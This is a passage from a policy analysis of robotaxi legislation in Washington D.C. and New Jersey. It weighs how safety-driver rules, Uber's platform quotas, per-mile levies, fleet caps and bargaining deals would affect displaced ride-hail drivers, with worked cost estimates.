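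Washington's existing safety-driver law is even stricter because it also bars commercial service, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). So when the committee rejected Allen's bill, it kept drivers' strongest protection but denied them bargaining rights and retraining money.

Concern about jobs probably played a large part. Collins (2026) reported in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* that activists and council members had argued over job losses as well as safety. Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, had written in October that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). "Rushing" seems a little unfair, since Rogers estimates that paid rides would probably not have started before 2028 even if the bill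 had passed in 2026. But drivers have more bargaining power before the city legalises robotaxis than they would have afterwards.

### Uber's quota

Popa (2026) reports in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* that Uber opposed Allen's bill and instead lobbied in Washington and New Jersey for a rule requiring robotaxis to share a platform with human drivers. Uber argues that a hybrid network gives drivers more time to adapt because it needs fewer robotaxis.

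That argument is sound but limited. On a platform with 100,000 rides a day, New Jersey's 85% rule would allow 15,000 robotaxi rides, enough for about 540 busy cars, and leave 85,000 for drivers. But the rule wouldn't guarantee drivers any particular hourly pay, and it would lapse after three years. If it began in 2027, it would end in 2030, just as Uber expects many more of its Lucids and Rivians.

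Waymo's driverless app could not meet the quota, and Sellers (2026) concludes in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that Uber allied with organised labour because of Waymo rather than to help workers. The rule could still help drivers, but one written mainly to protect them would probably last longer and include money for those who lose work.

### Levies, funds and fleet limits

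Allen's original bill would have charged robotaxis 15 cents a mile, and the revised version halved that rate. The levy would also have applied to empty miles, partly to discourage companies from letting cars circle without passengers, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). At 60 cents a ride, it would have cost the example car about $17 a day, which a busy car's earnings could cover.

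The levy would have raised very little for drivers, though. If all 800 cars had worked 330 days a year, it would have brought in about $4.4 million a year. Half would have gone to public transport and, for the first three years, a quarter, or $1.1 million a year, to retraining drivers. Split among 3,200 displaced drivers, the retraining money comes to about $1,040 each over the three years. Someone driving 25 hours a week at $24 an hour earns more than that in two weeks. The fund would also have had to cover the city's administrative costs first, and far fewer than 800 cars would have been operating at the start.

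The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* called for the same tax on every ride, whether or not a person was driving. That would raise more money and avoid penalising a technology that may be safer. But it would also make human drivers' rides more expensive, so drivers would partly pay for their own retraining.

The institute, which favours wider use of robotaxis, also wanted the limit on fleets raised to at least 600. A limit protects drivers more reliably than a small levy, because it holds even if robotaxis become very cheap. It also keeps robotaxis scarce, so passengers wait longer and companies face less pressure to cut fares. The limit of 200 per company might have suited Uber, which could offer several partners' cars on one app while Waymo had only its own 200. Raising the limits in the revised bill would have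 required new legislation, so drivers could have relied on them for some time.

### Bargaining for a share

Federal law generally gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively, so drivers need state or local laws to get that right. Massachusetts voters approved such a law in 2024. It lets drivers negotiate with Uber and Lyft, but not with Waymo, which employs no drivers and may be taking their rides.

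Winning higher pay per ride could also make the problem worse. If drivers secured a guarantee of $24 an hour and robotaxis then cut their work from 2 rides an hour to 1.7, Uber would have to pay them $14.12 a ride instead of $12. Using a robotaxi instead of a driver would then save Uber $2.12 more per ride. New York City's minimum pay rules carry a similar risk, because they take account of how much time drivers spend without passengers.

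In 1960, the union for dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted new cargo-handling machinery, and in return employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the Teamsters also used to adapt to new technology instead of obstructing it. But the dockworkers could make their deal because employers needed their cooperation, whereas drivers' strongest leverage is their influence over whether a state legalises robotaxis.

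A similar deal for drivers could put $1 from each robotaxi ride into a fund. At 28 rides a day, the fund would receive about $9,240 a year from each car, or $2,310 for each of the four drivers it replaces. Each ride would still cost $2.74 less than one with a driver. At 15 rides a day, however, the robotaxi would cost more than a driver even without the $1 payment, so there would be no savings to pay into the fund.
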